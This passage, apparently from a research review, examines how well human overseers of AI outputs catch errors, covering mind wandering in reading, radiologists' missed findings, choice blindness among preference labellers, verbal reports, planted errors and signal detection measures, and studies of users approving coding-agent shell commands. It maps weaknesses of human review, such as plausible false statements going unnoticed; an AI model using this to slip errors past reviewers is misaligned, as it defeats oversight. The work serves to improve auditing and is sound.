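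Confidence labels could have a similar effect. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified its answer, so there was no need to check it again. Another said the label would help them decide how much research to do. An auditor who compares two reviewers' scores therefore has to make sure both saw the same label.

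## Looking at an error without noticing it

A person can read every line of an output and still miss a mistake, just as some students in the spacecraft experiments opened every necessary reading but could not say what they showed. Most of the evidence on how this happens when people read or inspect images comes from research on mind wandering and studies of doctors reading scans and reports.

### Mindless reading

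Readers sometimes move their eyes down a page while thinking about something else, then realise at the bottom that they took in none of it. Psychologists usually study this by interrupting people as they read and asking whether their mind was on the text. Mézière, Hautala and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading*, cite an estimate that readers' minds wander for 20% to 40% of reading time. The figure may not apply to people who judge model outputs for a living, because they have more reason to concentrate than student volunteers but also read a lot of text they didn't choose.

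According to the psychologist Smallwood's cascade model of inattention, when a reader's mind wanders, they first stop processing individual words in detail. This weakens their grasp of sentences, and they end up with a vague or wrong idea of what the whole text means. An overseer in this state might read that a regulator approved a drug in March without noticing that, according to the previous paragraph, the drug's trial didn't end until that May.

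The model also suggests a marker of mind wandering. Attentive readers look longer at rare words than at common ones, and this difference should shrink when their minds wander. Several studies have found that it does. In one, by Reichle and colleagues, the difference shrank in the last few seconds before readers reported mind wandering, and in some of these short periods it was no longer significant. But the study had only four readers, and people read few words in a few seconds, so a real effect could easily fail to reach significance.

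Mézière and colleagues looked for a similar change in their own data from 56 people, who each read 30 test paragraphs of a novel. Readers skip common words more often than rare ones, and this tendency was about a tenth weaker when their minds wandered. A difference that small is detectable across hundreds of paragraphs but not in one.

Too few studies reported word rarity in a comparable form for the evidence to be pooled, so the meta-analysis covered 11 simpler measures instead, using 16 datasets from 23 articles. Only the first two measures in the table showed a significant difference.

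| Measure | Datasets | Change during mind wandering | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words never fixated | 7 | More | 0.24 (0.07 to 0.40) |
| Fixations per word | 4 | Fewer | 0.90 (0.30 to 1.50) |
| Average fixation length | 6 | Longer, not significant | 0.41 (−0.11 to 0.92) |
| Gaze duration on a word | 8 | Almost none | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) |
| Total time on a word | 7 | Almost none | 0.07 (−0.10 to 0.24) |

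The last two rows are evidence against treating reading time as a sign of attention. People spent about as long on each word when their minds wandered as when they were paying attention, and the intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but a small average difference.

The largest effect, fewer fixations per word, is also the least secure. Two of its four datasets come from a study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which raters judged which schoolchildren were reading mindlessly from displays of their eye movements. If the raters took sparse fixations as a sign of mindlessness, they would have picked children with fewer fixations per word whether or not mindless reading reduces fixations. The result for skipped words also includes these two datasets, but it draws on seven in total.

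None of these measures can show whether a particular reader was paying attention to a particular page. On the scale that Mézière and colleagues used for proportions, an effect of 0.24 would raise the share of words a reader skips from 40% to about 52%. People who judged model responses in the OASST-ETC study left about half the words unfixated, so 52% would look normal.

Combining many measures improves the detection of mind wandering, but the models still make many errors. In three papers that analysed the same group of 178 students, Bixler and D'Mello's models detected mind wandering with 59% to 74% accuracy. Suppose a model correctly classifies 70% of attentive pages and 70% of inattentive ones, and a labeller's mind wanders on 30 of 100 pages. The model will flag 21 of those 30 pages, but also 21 of the 70 that the labeller read attentively, so half its flags will be wrong. An auditor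 might use such a model to see whether attention declines over a long shift, but not to reject a particular label.

A more specific marker of mind wandering may be a failure to go back to a long word skipped by accident. Readers normally return to such words, but Mézière and colleagues found that they did so less often when their minds wandered. This was an exploratory result from one laboratory. According to Hooge and colleagues, researchers can study mind wandering only through a proxy, as they might study cheerfulness by recording smiles. Even the standard used to test the proxy is usually the reader's own report.

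### Search, recognition and decision errors

An attentive expert can also look at a fault and miss it. The best evidence comes from radiology, because researchers can track radiologists' eyes as they read scans with abnormalities in known places. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked the eyes of clinicians searching chest X-rays for nodules, which are small growths that may be cancerous, and grouped the missed nodules by how long the clinician had looked at them. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) reports the approximate share of misses in each group.

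| Type of miss | Gaze on the nodule | Usual interpretation | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search error | None | The clinician never looked there | 30% |
| Recognition error | One brief look | The clinician looked but saw nothing of interest | 25% |
| Decision error | Long or repeated looks | The clinician considered the spot and wrongly dismissed it | 45% |

The clinicians had therefore looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed. An auditor who assumed from the gaze data that they had properly checked those parts of the image would have been wrong each time.

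How a missed nodule is classified depends on how close to it a fixation must land to count as looking at it. In one study, radiologists found nodules most effectively within 3.5 degrees of where they were looking, or about 3.7 centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. In another, detection fell by half at 5 degrees. An analyst who draws a larger circle around each nodule will count fewer search errors and more of the other two kinds.

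Whether a miss counts as a decision error depends partly on how long the analyst requires a look to last. A clinician who looks for slightly longer than the cut-off may have had the same thoughts as one who looks for slightly less. A long look might mean that the clinician suspected a nodule, or that they were puzzling over two overlapping ribs and never noticed the nodule.

Reviews of radiologists' mistakes give a different split. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) reports that radiologists fail to see the abnormality in 60% to 80% of errors, and see it but misjudge it in 20% to 40%. Kundel and colleagues' figures are 55% and 45%. The gap may be due to different cases or to the method. Reviewers who have only the written report can't distinguish an abnormality that the radiologist considered and silently dismissed from one the radiologist never saw.

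Sorting misses by gaze has corrected at least one mistaken explanation. Radiologists who find one abnormality become less likely to report a second. When Berbaum and colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes on chest X-rays, they found that the radiologists had usually looked at the second abnormality they missed. Very few of these misses were search errors, while 35% were recognition errors and 58% decision errors. Researchers had named the effect "satisfaction of search" because they assumed that people stopped looking once they had found something. The mix varies by task, and in some other studies search errors were the most common kind. A red-team reviewer who overlooks a second harmful passage after finding the first may likewise have read to the end, so telling reviewers to keep reading might not help.

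### The gorilla in the lung scan

In the best-known case of experts missing something in plain view, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search stacks of lung scans for nodules, and added a picture of a gorilla to the last stack. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule and appeared in five consecutive slices. Twenty radiologists did not report it, although 12 of them had looked straight at it. On average, the 20 who missed it spent nearly six seconds on the five slices but only a third of a second on the gorilla. Wu and Wolfe regard most of these misses as recognition errors.

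Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when someone concentrating on one thing fails to notice something else that is visible and unexpected. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews 14 articles and argues that many of the studies don't clearly demonstrate it. A study does so only if the object is a complete surprise, the main task doesn't involve finding it, and the researchers directly measure whether people noticed it. By this standard, a reviewer who is told to look for false claims and misses one has not shown inattentional blindness.

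People who score well on tests of attention tend to be better at finding things they know to look for, but a meta-analysis of 38 articles found little sign that they notice more of what they don't expect. Hults and colleagues suggest adding a second review by someone with a different goal, who might be looking for what the first reviewer doesn't expect. For example, one person could check a model's answer for dangerous instructions while another checks it for private information.

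They also call fixation a poor proxy for noticing. In a simulation by Al-Moteri and colleagues, 26 of 40 nursing students looked at a patient's worsening vital signs for at least 200 milliseconds but did not address the problem. PreferRead would have counted a look that long at a word as coverage. The students may have seen the numbers without knowing what they meant, so the result doesn't prove that they failed to notice them. But a measure based on gaze alone would have counted all 26 as having checked the vital signs.

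### An out-of-place sentence

Most AI outputs that people review are text. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) tested whether physicians notice an odd sentence in a written report. They gave 90 physicians four radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe any abnormalities, grade their severity and propose a next step. In one report, a sentence that did not belong there was placed between two sentences about bones. For 46 physicians, it was part of a normal eye examination, "The pupils were equal, round, and reactive to light". For the other 44, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who* warning them not to blink.

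Of the 90, 43 (47.8%) mentioned the sentence. The rate was 75.0% for the television quote and 21.7% for the eye examination. Faculty physicians mentioned it more often than residents (60.7% versus 43.3%), but the difference was not significant.

Kates and colleagues did not use eye tracking, but the two rates allow a rough estimate of how many physicians read the eye sentence without mentioning it. The physicians received one version or the other at random, and three quarters of one group noticed the quote, so about three quarters of the other group probably read that far too. If so, roughly half of the physicians who received the eye examination read it and said nothing. The true figure could be lower, because even someone who is only skimming may notice a strange quotation.

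A physician's silence is also weak evidence that they missed the error. The physicians' task was to list abnormalities, and the inserted sentence described a normal finding. Some may have recognised it as a harmless mistake and moved on, and Kates and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated detection. The result is still a warning for anyone who reviews model outputs, because a false statement in them usually matches the tone and vocabulary of the true ones around it, which makes it more like the eye examination than the television quote.

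### Whether these misses matter

Experts also miss unexpected findings that matter. Several radiologists have pointed out that the gorilla was not a tumour. Radiologists have reason to look for a second disease, because a patient being checked for one may have another, but they have no reason to look for a gorilla. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with findings that do occur in patients. They asked 50 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, and 33 (66%) did not report a large breast mass in the final scan. Fifteen (30%) did not report swollen lymph nodes. The objection explains some of the 83% who missed the gorilla.

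Ignoring what doesn't matter can be part of doing a job well. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, asked fingerprint analysts and novices to decide whether pairs of prints matched. For half of each group, the last pair contained a large gorilla formed by thickened ridges. Analysts learn to disregard ridge thickness because it depends on how hard the finger pressed. Only 2 of 20 analysts noticed the gorilla, compared with 9 of 20 novices. Yet the analysts spent about twice as long on that pair, and they judged 93% of all pairs correctly, compared with 69% for novices. The difference in noticing was significant only when the researchers counted people who mentioned the gorilla after follow-up questions. When the gorilla was small and at the edge of the print, the groups did not differ significantly. An auditor who tested reviewers with an irrelevant oddity could therefore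 give low scores to some of the best ones.

Experts have done better than novices in other studies. Four of the 24 radiologists in Drew and colleagues' experiment noticed the gorilla, compared with none of 25 people without medical training. In a simulated traffic stop, about a third of experienced police officers missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees. But 83% of medical students noticed a patient's head move in a video of an operation, compared with 42% of anaesthetists. Hults and colleagues consider the evidence on medical expertise unsettled, mainly because most of the studies were small. Specialists are better at finding expected faults, but they may still miss unexpected ones.

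People who report noticing nothing may still have seen something. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) describes five experiments with 25,000 participants in total. In the first, participants judged which line of a cross was longer, and on the last trial a red line appeared to one side. Of those who said they had noticed nothing unusual, 63.6% then correctly chose which side it had been on, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This could happen if about 27% of them knew the answer and the rest guessed, or if many of them had a faint impression of the line. Later experiments included trials with no extra line, which showed that people were generally biased towards saying they had noticed nothing.

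This makes "blindness" too strong a word for at least some of these cases. It doesn't make the overseer much more reliable, because a vague impression that emerges only in response to a leading question has had no effect on the verdict.

### What gaze can rule out

People can also see things they never look at directly, and experts learn where they don't need to look, so looking at only a small part of an image is poor evidence of carelessness. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which radiologists saw chest X-rays for a fifth of a second, too briefly to move their eyes, and still classified about 70% correctly. In another, radiologists who glimpsed a mammogram could tell better than chance whether it was abnormal, but could not say where the problem was. In a study of lung scans, radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue on average, but that tissue included 75% of the nodules.

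People can make out letters only close to the point they are looking at. They may read a word without looking directly at it, but they cannot read a paragraph while looking several paragraphs away. If the only sign of a fault is in one paragraph, and an accurate eye tracker records no fixations on or near it, a correct rejection almost certainly came from prior knowledge, some other objection or luck.

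A fixation on an error is not firm evidence that the reviewer noticed it. Suppose three reviewers each look at a false sentence for half a second and then approve the output. Their gaze recordings could be identical even if one was thinking about something else, one believed the sentence, and one knew it was false but thought the error too minor to matter.

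## What overseers say about how they judged

An auditor could try to tell those three reviewers apart by asking what they were thinking. The one who knew the sentence was false could say so, and the one who was daydreaming might admit it. But people also give confident explanations for judgements they made for other reasons, and sometimes for judgements they never made. How reliable an overseer's account is depends on what the auditor asks and how soon after the verdict they ask it.

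### Four kinds of report

Overseers can think aloud, saying whatever comes to mind as they work, or explain a verdict afterwards. They can also comment on a replay of their own session, perhaps with their gaze marked on the screen. On some labelling platforms, labellers are asked to write a sentence or two justifying each choice.

Only thinking aloud produces a record before the overseer decides. Watching a replay of their session can remind overseers of a doubt they had forgotten, but they can also see the cursor stop at a figure and infer what they were doing instead of remembering it. Labellers who write a rationale while the responses are still visible can likewise find a reason after choosing.

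Researchers sometimes treat written rationales as a record of how people decided. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a way to derive principles for AI systems from annotators' choices and rationales. It argues that the rationales bring the principles closer to the annotators' "true underlying reasoning", but concedes that nobody can recover the exact principles from such data. Psychologists have disputed for almost fifty years whether people's rationales can reveal how they reasoned.

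### Plausible reasons and actual ones

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a test disguised as a consumer survey. Fifty-two passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were identical. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer asked.

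In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. His accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same in both versions, but most of the students who saw the cold one found them irritating. They said these traits had made them dislike him, when their dislike had made the traits irritating to them.

People also attribute their judgements to things that had no influence on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from a novel, leaving out a passage about a messy crib for some of them. Cutting the passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted a similar effect. Nisbett and Wilson infer that people who explain a judgement often rely on a theory about what usually causes such judgements rather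 than remembering what happened. Their explanations will be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations where they expected people to be mistaken, so these experiments do not show how often everyday explanations are wrong. They add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'.

### Reports of thoughts and requests for reasons

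Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on the question. In their model, short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to at any moment. At Level 1, people voice thoughts that are already in words, such as a sentence they are reading. At Level 2, they first have to put something, such as a mental image, into words. At Level 3, they select, infer or explain, which brings in information they were not attending to and can change how they think. Thinking aloud needs only the first two levels, but giving reasons usually requires the third.

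On this account, the shoppers could not report the effect of position because they had never attended to it. The students who judged the effect of a passage had to compare the scene with a version they had not read, so they could not have remembered the answer. Nisbett and Wilson also asked many of their questions too late, when people no longer had the relevant thoughts in mind.

When people report what they are thinking as they act, their actions usually match. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, which Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated a rule on each trial and then followed it on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But sorting cards by a rule is a deliberate task, and a choice between two essays may depend much more on impressions that never become explicit thoughts.

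The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do and what intermediate results they have reached. Ericsson and Simon point out that these are exactly the things people can report under their model.

Suppose a labeller compares two answers about how to end a lease, chooses the first mainly because it is longer, and writes that it is "more accurate and complete". Nisbett and Wilson would expect this, because accuracy is a more plausible reason than length. Ericsson and Simon would also distrust the rationale, because the platform asked for a reason rather than for what the labeller was thinking. But if the labeller had noticed while reading that the second answer gave the wrong notice period, Ericsson and Simon would expect the labeller to be able to report that thought straight afterwards. Nisbett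 and Wilson could accept that report and still doubt that the error decided the choice. The report would be good evidence that the labeller noticed the error, but weaker evidence that the error affected the verdict.

Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with students who had not read the passage suggests a way to test labellers' rationales. An auditor could show other people the same answers and the labeller's verdict, and ask them to justify the verdict. If nobody can tell their justifications from the labellers' own, the rationales provide no more information about how the labellers decided than an outsider could have guessed.

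When a person's report leaves out a thought, that is only weak evidence that they never had it. Ericsson and Simon note that practised steps become automatic and drop out of people's reports, so an experienced reviewer may have the least to say. They quote the psychologist Duncker's view that a protocol (a transcript of someone thinking aloud) is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". They also cite a creativity test in which people produced different numbers and kinds of ideas in writing than in speech, and writing was linked to self-censorship. Labellers who write rationales for the company that pays them have a reason to censor themselves.

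### What talking changes

*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies covering nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who talked while doing a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (*r* = −0.03), but describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it. Tasks tended to take longer with all the procedures.

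The improvement complicates audits, because labellers who have to explain each choice during an audit may judge better than they normally do. The near-zero average effect of thinking aloud is more reassuring, although it may hide gains on some tasks and losses on others.

Talking while working could also change how people work without changing how well they perform. *Methodological issues in judgment and decision‐making research* (1993) tested this by comparing spoken protocols with computer records of the information people looked up. Talking made the task take longer but did not affect how much people looked up, the pattern of their searches, or the accuracy of their judgements. The spoken protocols missed some of the searches that the computer recorded, so the article recommends using computer records to study what people look up and speech to study how they use it. People voiced fewer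 evaluations when they talked while using the computer, though practice with the computer beforehand might prevent this.

Godfroid and Spino (2015), in *Reconceptualizing Reactivity of Think-Alouds and Eye Tracking*, asked 102 advanced learners of English to read short texts silently, while thinking aloud, or with an eye tracker running. Because finding no significant difference does not show that there is none, they added equivalence tests, which check whether any difference is small enough to ignore. Neither thinking aloud nor eye tracking affected comprehension, but thinking aloud slightly improved the learners' recognition of made-up words in the texts.

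In Choi and Arguello's *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking* (2026), 44 people thought aloud while they spent half an hour searching the web and taking notes on how gut bacteria affect health. When they later described how thinking aloud had affected them, eight said it divided their attention, seven said it took extra time, and five said it made them more deliberate. One said they took the research more seriously for fear of sounding stupid. The study had no comparison group that worked silently, and Nisbett and Wilson's objection applies to these answers too, since people were explaining influences on their own thinking. If the effects are real, a reviewer who thinks aloud may check more carefully than usual.

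Spoken protocols are also slow to analyse. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues suggest that automatic transcription could remove much of that work, but say that the method has had limited success in recent research on decisions.

### Defending a choice they did not make

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested preference labellers with a trick that Johansson, Hall and colleagues first reported in 2005. The earlier researchers asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, many explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

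Wu had 50 online workers each choose the better response in 20 pairs of short AI responses. After ten of the choices, Wu showed the worker a single response on a new page, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. In four of the ten cases, it was the response they had rejected. The page did not show the other response or any A or B labels.

Workers pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9.0%), and 39 of the 50 workers pointed out none. Their justifications for the swapped responses were similar in length and timing to genuine ones. One worker had chosen an answer linking Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown a rival answer instead, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, the worker praised it as "specific and accurate". Other justifications drew on the response the worker had actually chosen, or were vague enough to fit either.

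Some features of the design may have kept the detection rate low. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the worker said outright that they had not chosen the response; criticising it was not enough. The minimum difference between the two responses was also only a little over 0.1 on an edit-distance scale from 0 to 1, so some pairs could have been very similar.

People sometimes notice a swap without reporting it. Nine workers who had objected to none of the swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested 41 people who chose between colour photographs, with eight swaps each. People objected to 56.4% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers revealed the trick, they correctly picked out 84.5% of the swapped pairs, including about five in six of those they had not mentioned. Their pupils had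 also widened at swaps they did not report. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* found a similar gap, with people detecting 18.9% of swaps immediately and 60.9% at some point.

Participants in Grassi and colleagues' study might have worked out some of the swaps afterwards, by remembering that they had explained a picture they liked less. The pupil data are better evidence that they noticed at the time, but only on average, since pupil size distinguished swapped from ordinary trials with 65.5% accuracy. Of the ten people who never objected during the experiment, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen.

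Wu argues that labellers who notice a swap and say nothing corrupt the training data as much as those who miss it. That would be true if platforms stored the swapped choice, but they ordinarily store the choice the labeller made before writing a rationale. The experiment therefore does not show that the original labels were wrong, though labellers might still choose differently a second time. It shows that a fluent rationale is poor evidence of how someone chose, because people can write one for either response. Specific details in a rationale are better evidence that the labeller read the responses, but the labeller may have read them after choosing.

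### Interviews combined with eye tracking

An auditor can learn more from an interview by comparing it with another record. In *Raters’ scoring process in assessment of interpreting*, Han, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tracked the gaze of 35 teachers and students as they scored 12 recordings of English-to-Chinese interpreting. The screen showed the English source text, a rating scale and an audio player. After every four recordings, the researchers asked the raters how they had used the source text and the scale, and how they had evaluated the last recording.

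The raters' gaze and interviews both indicated that, of the scale's three criteria, completeness of information mattered most to them. They looked at it longest and talked about it most. Habit may explain part of the difference in gaze, because completeness was the leftmost criterion.

The interviews were most useful where gaze data alone could be misleading. Raters who spent more time looking at the source text spent less looking at the scale (*r* = −0.49), which might suggest that they were ignoring the criteria. But one rater said that with experience they no longer needed to check the scale, though they still read the source text. Raters also said they gave a tentative score after the opening segments, and that they stopped reading or listening when a performance was very poor, which Han and colleagues call "strategic ignoring". Interviews could likewise help explain why a labeller looked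 at little of a very poor response.

Despite these shortcuts, each group's scores correlated above 0.95 with scores from ten experienced raters in an earlier study. Because this result is for groups, individual raters could still have been careless.

An audit would need to compare what each person says more closely with where they looked. Han and colleagues analysed raters' answers to general questions about using the source text and the scale. Ericsson and Simon think such questions encourage people to theorise. Some raters said they focused on numbers in the source text, but the gaze analysis could not confirm this because it treated the text as one region. An auditor could instead replay a short stretch of one session, ask what the person was doing, and compare the answer with their gaze during that stretch.

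### What to ask, and when

Ericsson and Simon's model supports asking overseers about one particular item, soon after the verdict. The auditor should ask what the output said before asking why the overseer preferred it, because an overseer who has just explained a preference may remember the text in a way that fits the explanation. The auditor can also check answers about content against the output, but has no direct way to check whether a stated reason is right.

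The output should be off the screen, or the overseer can simply read the answers from it. For the two answers about ending a lease, the auditor could ask these questions in order:

| Question | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|
| What did each answer tell the tenant to do? | Whether the labeller took in the main content |
| What notice period did each one give? | Whether the labeller took in the passage with the error |
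| What do you remember thinking as you read them? | Doubts and comparisons that the labeller was aware of |
| What did you look up, if anything, and what did you find? | Whether the labeller checked a claim and understood the result |
| Why did you prefer the first answer? | What the labeller considers a good reason |

The wording of a question matters as much as the order. Ericsson and Simon compare asking people whether they used a particular subgoal with letting them describe their thoughts freely. When asked directly, people can say yes whether or not they used it, so an unprompted mention is stronger evidence. "Did you check the notice period?" is a poor question for the same reason, because the labeller can infer from it what they should have done.

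These questions have the same limits as the recall questionnaire in the spacecraft experiments, so an auditor can ask each person about only a few items and can't warn them beforehand. To estimate how many wrong answers are due to forgetting, the auditor could ask the same questions of people who have just read the item aloud.

Asking labellers for a reason at the end is still worthwhile. A labeller who says the first answer was better because it was longer may have read both carefully but misunderstood the guidelines. In that case, the labeller needs better instructions, not a warning about carelessness.

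## Planting known errors and counting how many are caught

To ask an evaluator about a passage that contains an error, an auditor must already know where the error is. The auditor can also use this knowledge without an interview, by planting a known error in the material under review and recording whether the evaluator rejects it. This tests the whole review process, from how the material is displayed to the evaluator's verdict. Researchers can also use planted errors to check whether long reading times or opened sources are signs of scrutiny. If they are, they should be more common when people catch the errors than when they miss them.

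### Gold questions, projected weapons and altered outputs

Crowdsourcing platforms mix gold questions, whose answers they already know, into ordinary work. According to *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), this lets a platform automatically estimate how accurate its results are and how much to trust each worker. The main threat to the method is a skewed set of answers, which lets a worker score well by always giving the most common answer without reading the questions.

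*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) sets two conditions for gold questions. They need certain answers, because a labeller who gives the "wrong" answer on a close pair may have thought hard about it. They should also match the other items in format and distribution. Both conditions are hard to meet together in preference labelling, where many ordinary pairs have no certain answer. An auditor could copy a good response, change one fact, and ask labellers to choose between the original and the copy. The answer is then certain even if the change is hard to spot, but labellers may suspect a test when two responses are nearly identical.

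Airports have used planted errors on a much larger scale. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it had added one. Airports calculate each screener's hit rate, the share of projected threats they detected. Under European Union rules, screeners whose rate is too low need further training.

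*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. It compared the screeners' hit rates with their results on 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener's odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half for each increase of one standard deviation in hit rate. This is good evidence that the rate at which people catch planted errors can predict how well they catch real ones. But both measures count only catches, so a screener who calls almost every bag suspicious would do well on both. The researchers had no usable data on false alarms to check for this.

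Screeners detected 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for projected threats. Some projected threats may be easier to spot because they look artificial. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from an airport's system. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible artefact or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. An overseer who catches 90% of planted errors may therefore catch a smaller share of real ones, even if they haven't learned to recognise the checks.

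### Telling sharp reviewers from suspicious ones

Signal detection theory separates how well a reviewer distinguishes faulty outputs from good ones and how ready they are to reject anything. It needs the hit rate, *H*, which is the share of faulty outputs the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, the share of good outputs they reject. The function *z* converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. The two measures are:

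*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity, *d′*, is zero when an evaluator rejects good and faulty outputs equally often, and rises as the evaluator gets better at telling the two apart. The criterion, *c*, is positive for an evaluator who is reluctant to reject outputs and negative for one who is inclined to reject them.

Suppose that two reviewers both catch half the planted faults.

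| Reviewer | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 1% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| Ben | 50% | 30% | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Anna and Ben have the same hit rate, but in a batch of 1,000 outputs, 20 of them faulty, Anna would wrongly reject about 10 good outputs and Ben about 294. Ben's hit rate is only modestly higher than if he rejected 30% of outputs at random.

The same calculation helps interpret the experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, where presenting the facts differently reduced approval of both unsafe and legitimate requests. Pooled over participants, *d′* rises from about 1.3 with the conventional prompt to 1.8 with the final presentation, which means people got better at telling the two kinds of request apart. They also became more willing to refuse, as *c* falls from about 0.8 to 0.2.

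Both formulas break down when a reviewer makes no false alarms, because *z*(0) is infinitely negative. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, used a common correction, adding half an error. The result then depends on how many good outputs the reviewer saw. Half an error in 50 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%, while half an error in 500 gives 0.1%, which raises *d′* by about 0.76 for the same hit rate. An auditor should therefore compare reviewers on similar numbers of good outputs. An expert should also check those outputs in advance, since a reviewer who rejects one may have found a real fault that nobody planted.

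### One dangerous command per session

The dangerous command in the coding study that Anthropic reported in August 2026 was also a planted error. The vendor changed only the text of the prompt, so approving it did not run anything dangerous. Of 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command (13.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11.5% to 15.7%). The refusal rate was about 17% early in sessions and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habit or fatigue could explain this drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who approved prompts without reading them may also have worked faster and so reached 50 prompts more often. Anthropic does not report whether the vendor randomised when the command appeared.

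With one command per person, the study measures the group's average precisely but provides very little information about any individual. It also gives no false-alarm rate, so nobody can calculate the testers' sensitivity (*d′*). Sensitivity would be about 0.8 if they refused 3% of harmless commands and about 1.5 if they refused 0.5%.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that it allowed. Anthropic used the result to justify making the check the default in Claude Code. The result is weaker support for that decision because the testers were not working on their own code, and developers who know a project may recognise that a command would delete something important.

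According to the same article, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. These figures alone don't prove that users are inattentive. The approval rate for prompts was 93% in an earlier Anthropic article, and the increase could mean that users had become less careful or that the agent was proposing fewer bad commands.

The prompts are also a selected group. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. If these rules mostly remove safe commands, a larger share of the remaining prompts would deserve refusal, which would make the 97% figure look worse. But the most trusting users may have turned off most of their prompts, so more of the data would come from cautious users.

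### Whether traces predict catches

Planted errors can show which traces distinguish people who catch a fault from people who miss it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the visible checks in two, and passed them but contained a silent defect in two. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39.4%).

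| Measure | Silent defect resolved | Silent defect unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Time on task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| Self-rated thoroughness, out of 5 | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Self-rated confidence in the second round, out of 5 | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Fixations per minute | 147 | 167 |

The groups clearly differed in time spent, but people who found a defect then had to fix it, so some of their extra time probably came after they had noticed the problem. The same is probably true of the spacecraft students who slowed down at a contradiction. An auditor who wants to test whether time spent is a sign of scrutiny should measure only the time until the overseer first reacts to the fault.

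Dissanayake and colleagues found that, across all silent-defect tasks, participants made fewer gaze fixations per minute when they resolved the defect. But the 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed another made 7.4 more fixations per minute on the one they resolved. The overall difference therefore came partly from differences between people, and after further adjustments the link between fixation rate and resolving the defect was too uncertain to be useful. Heart and breathing measures did not differ between the groups.

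Participants' confidence was a poor measure of how well they had checked the code. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5. Self-rated thoroughness was a better measure, mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings. People who generally rated their thoroughness highly were not significantly more thorough than others.

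Review time and confidence can also change without a change in accuracy. In user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking an agent's record of its actions missed small errors with large effects. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. A minimum review time based on the old interface would have made people using the new one look careless.

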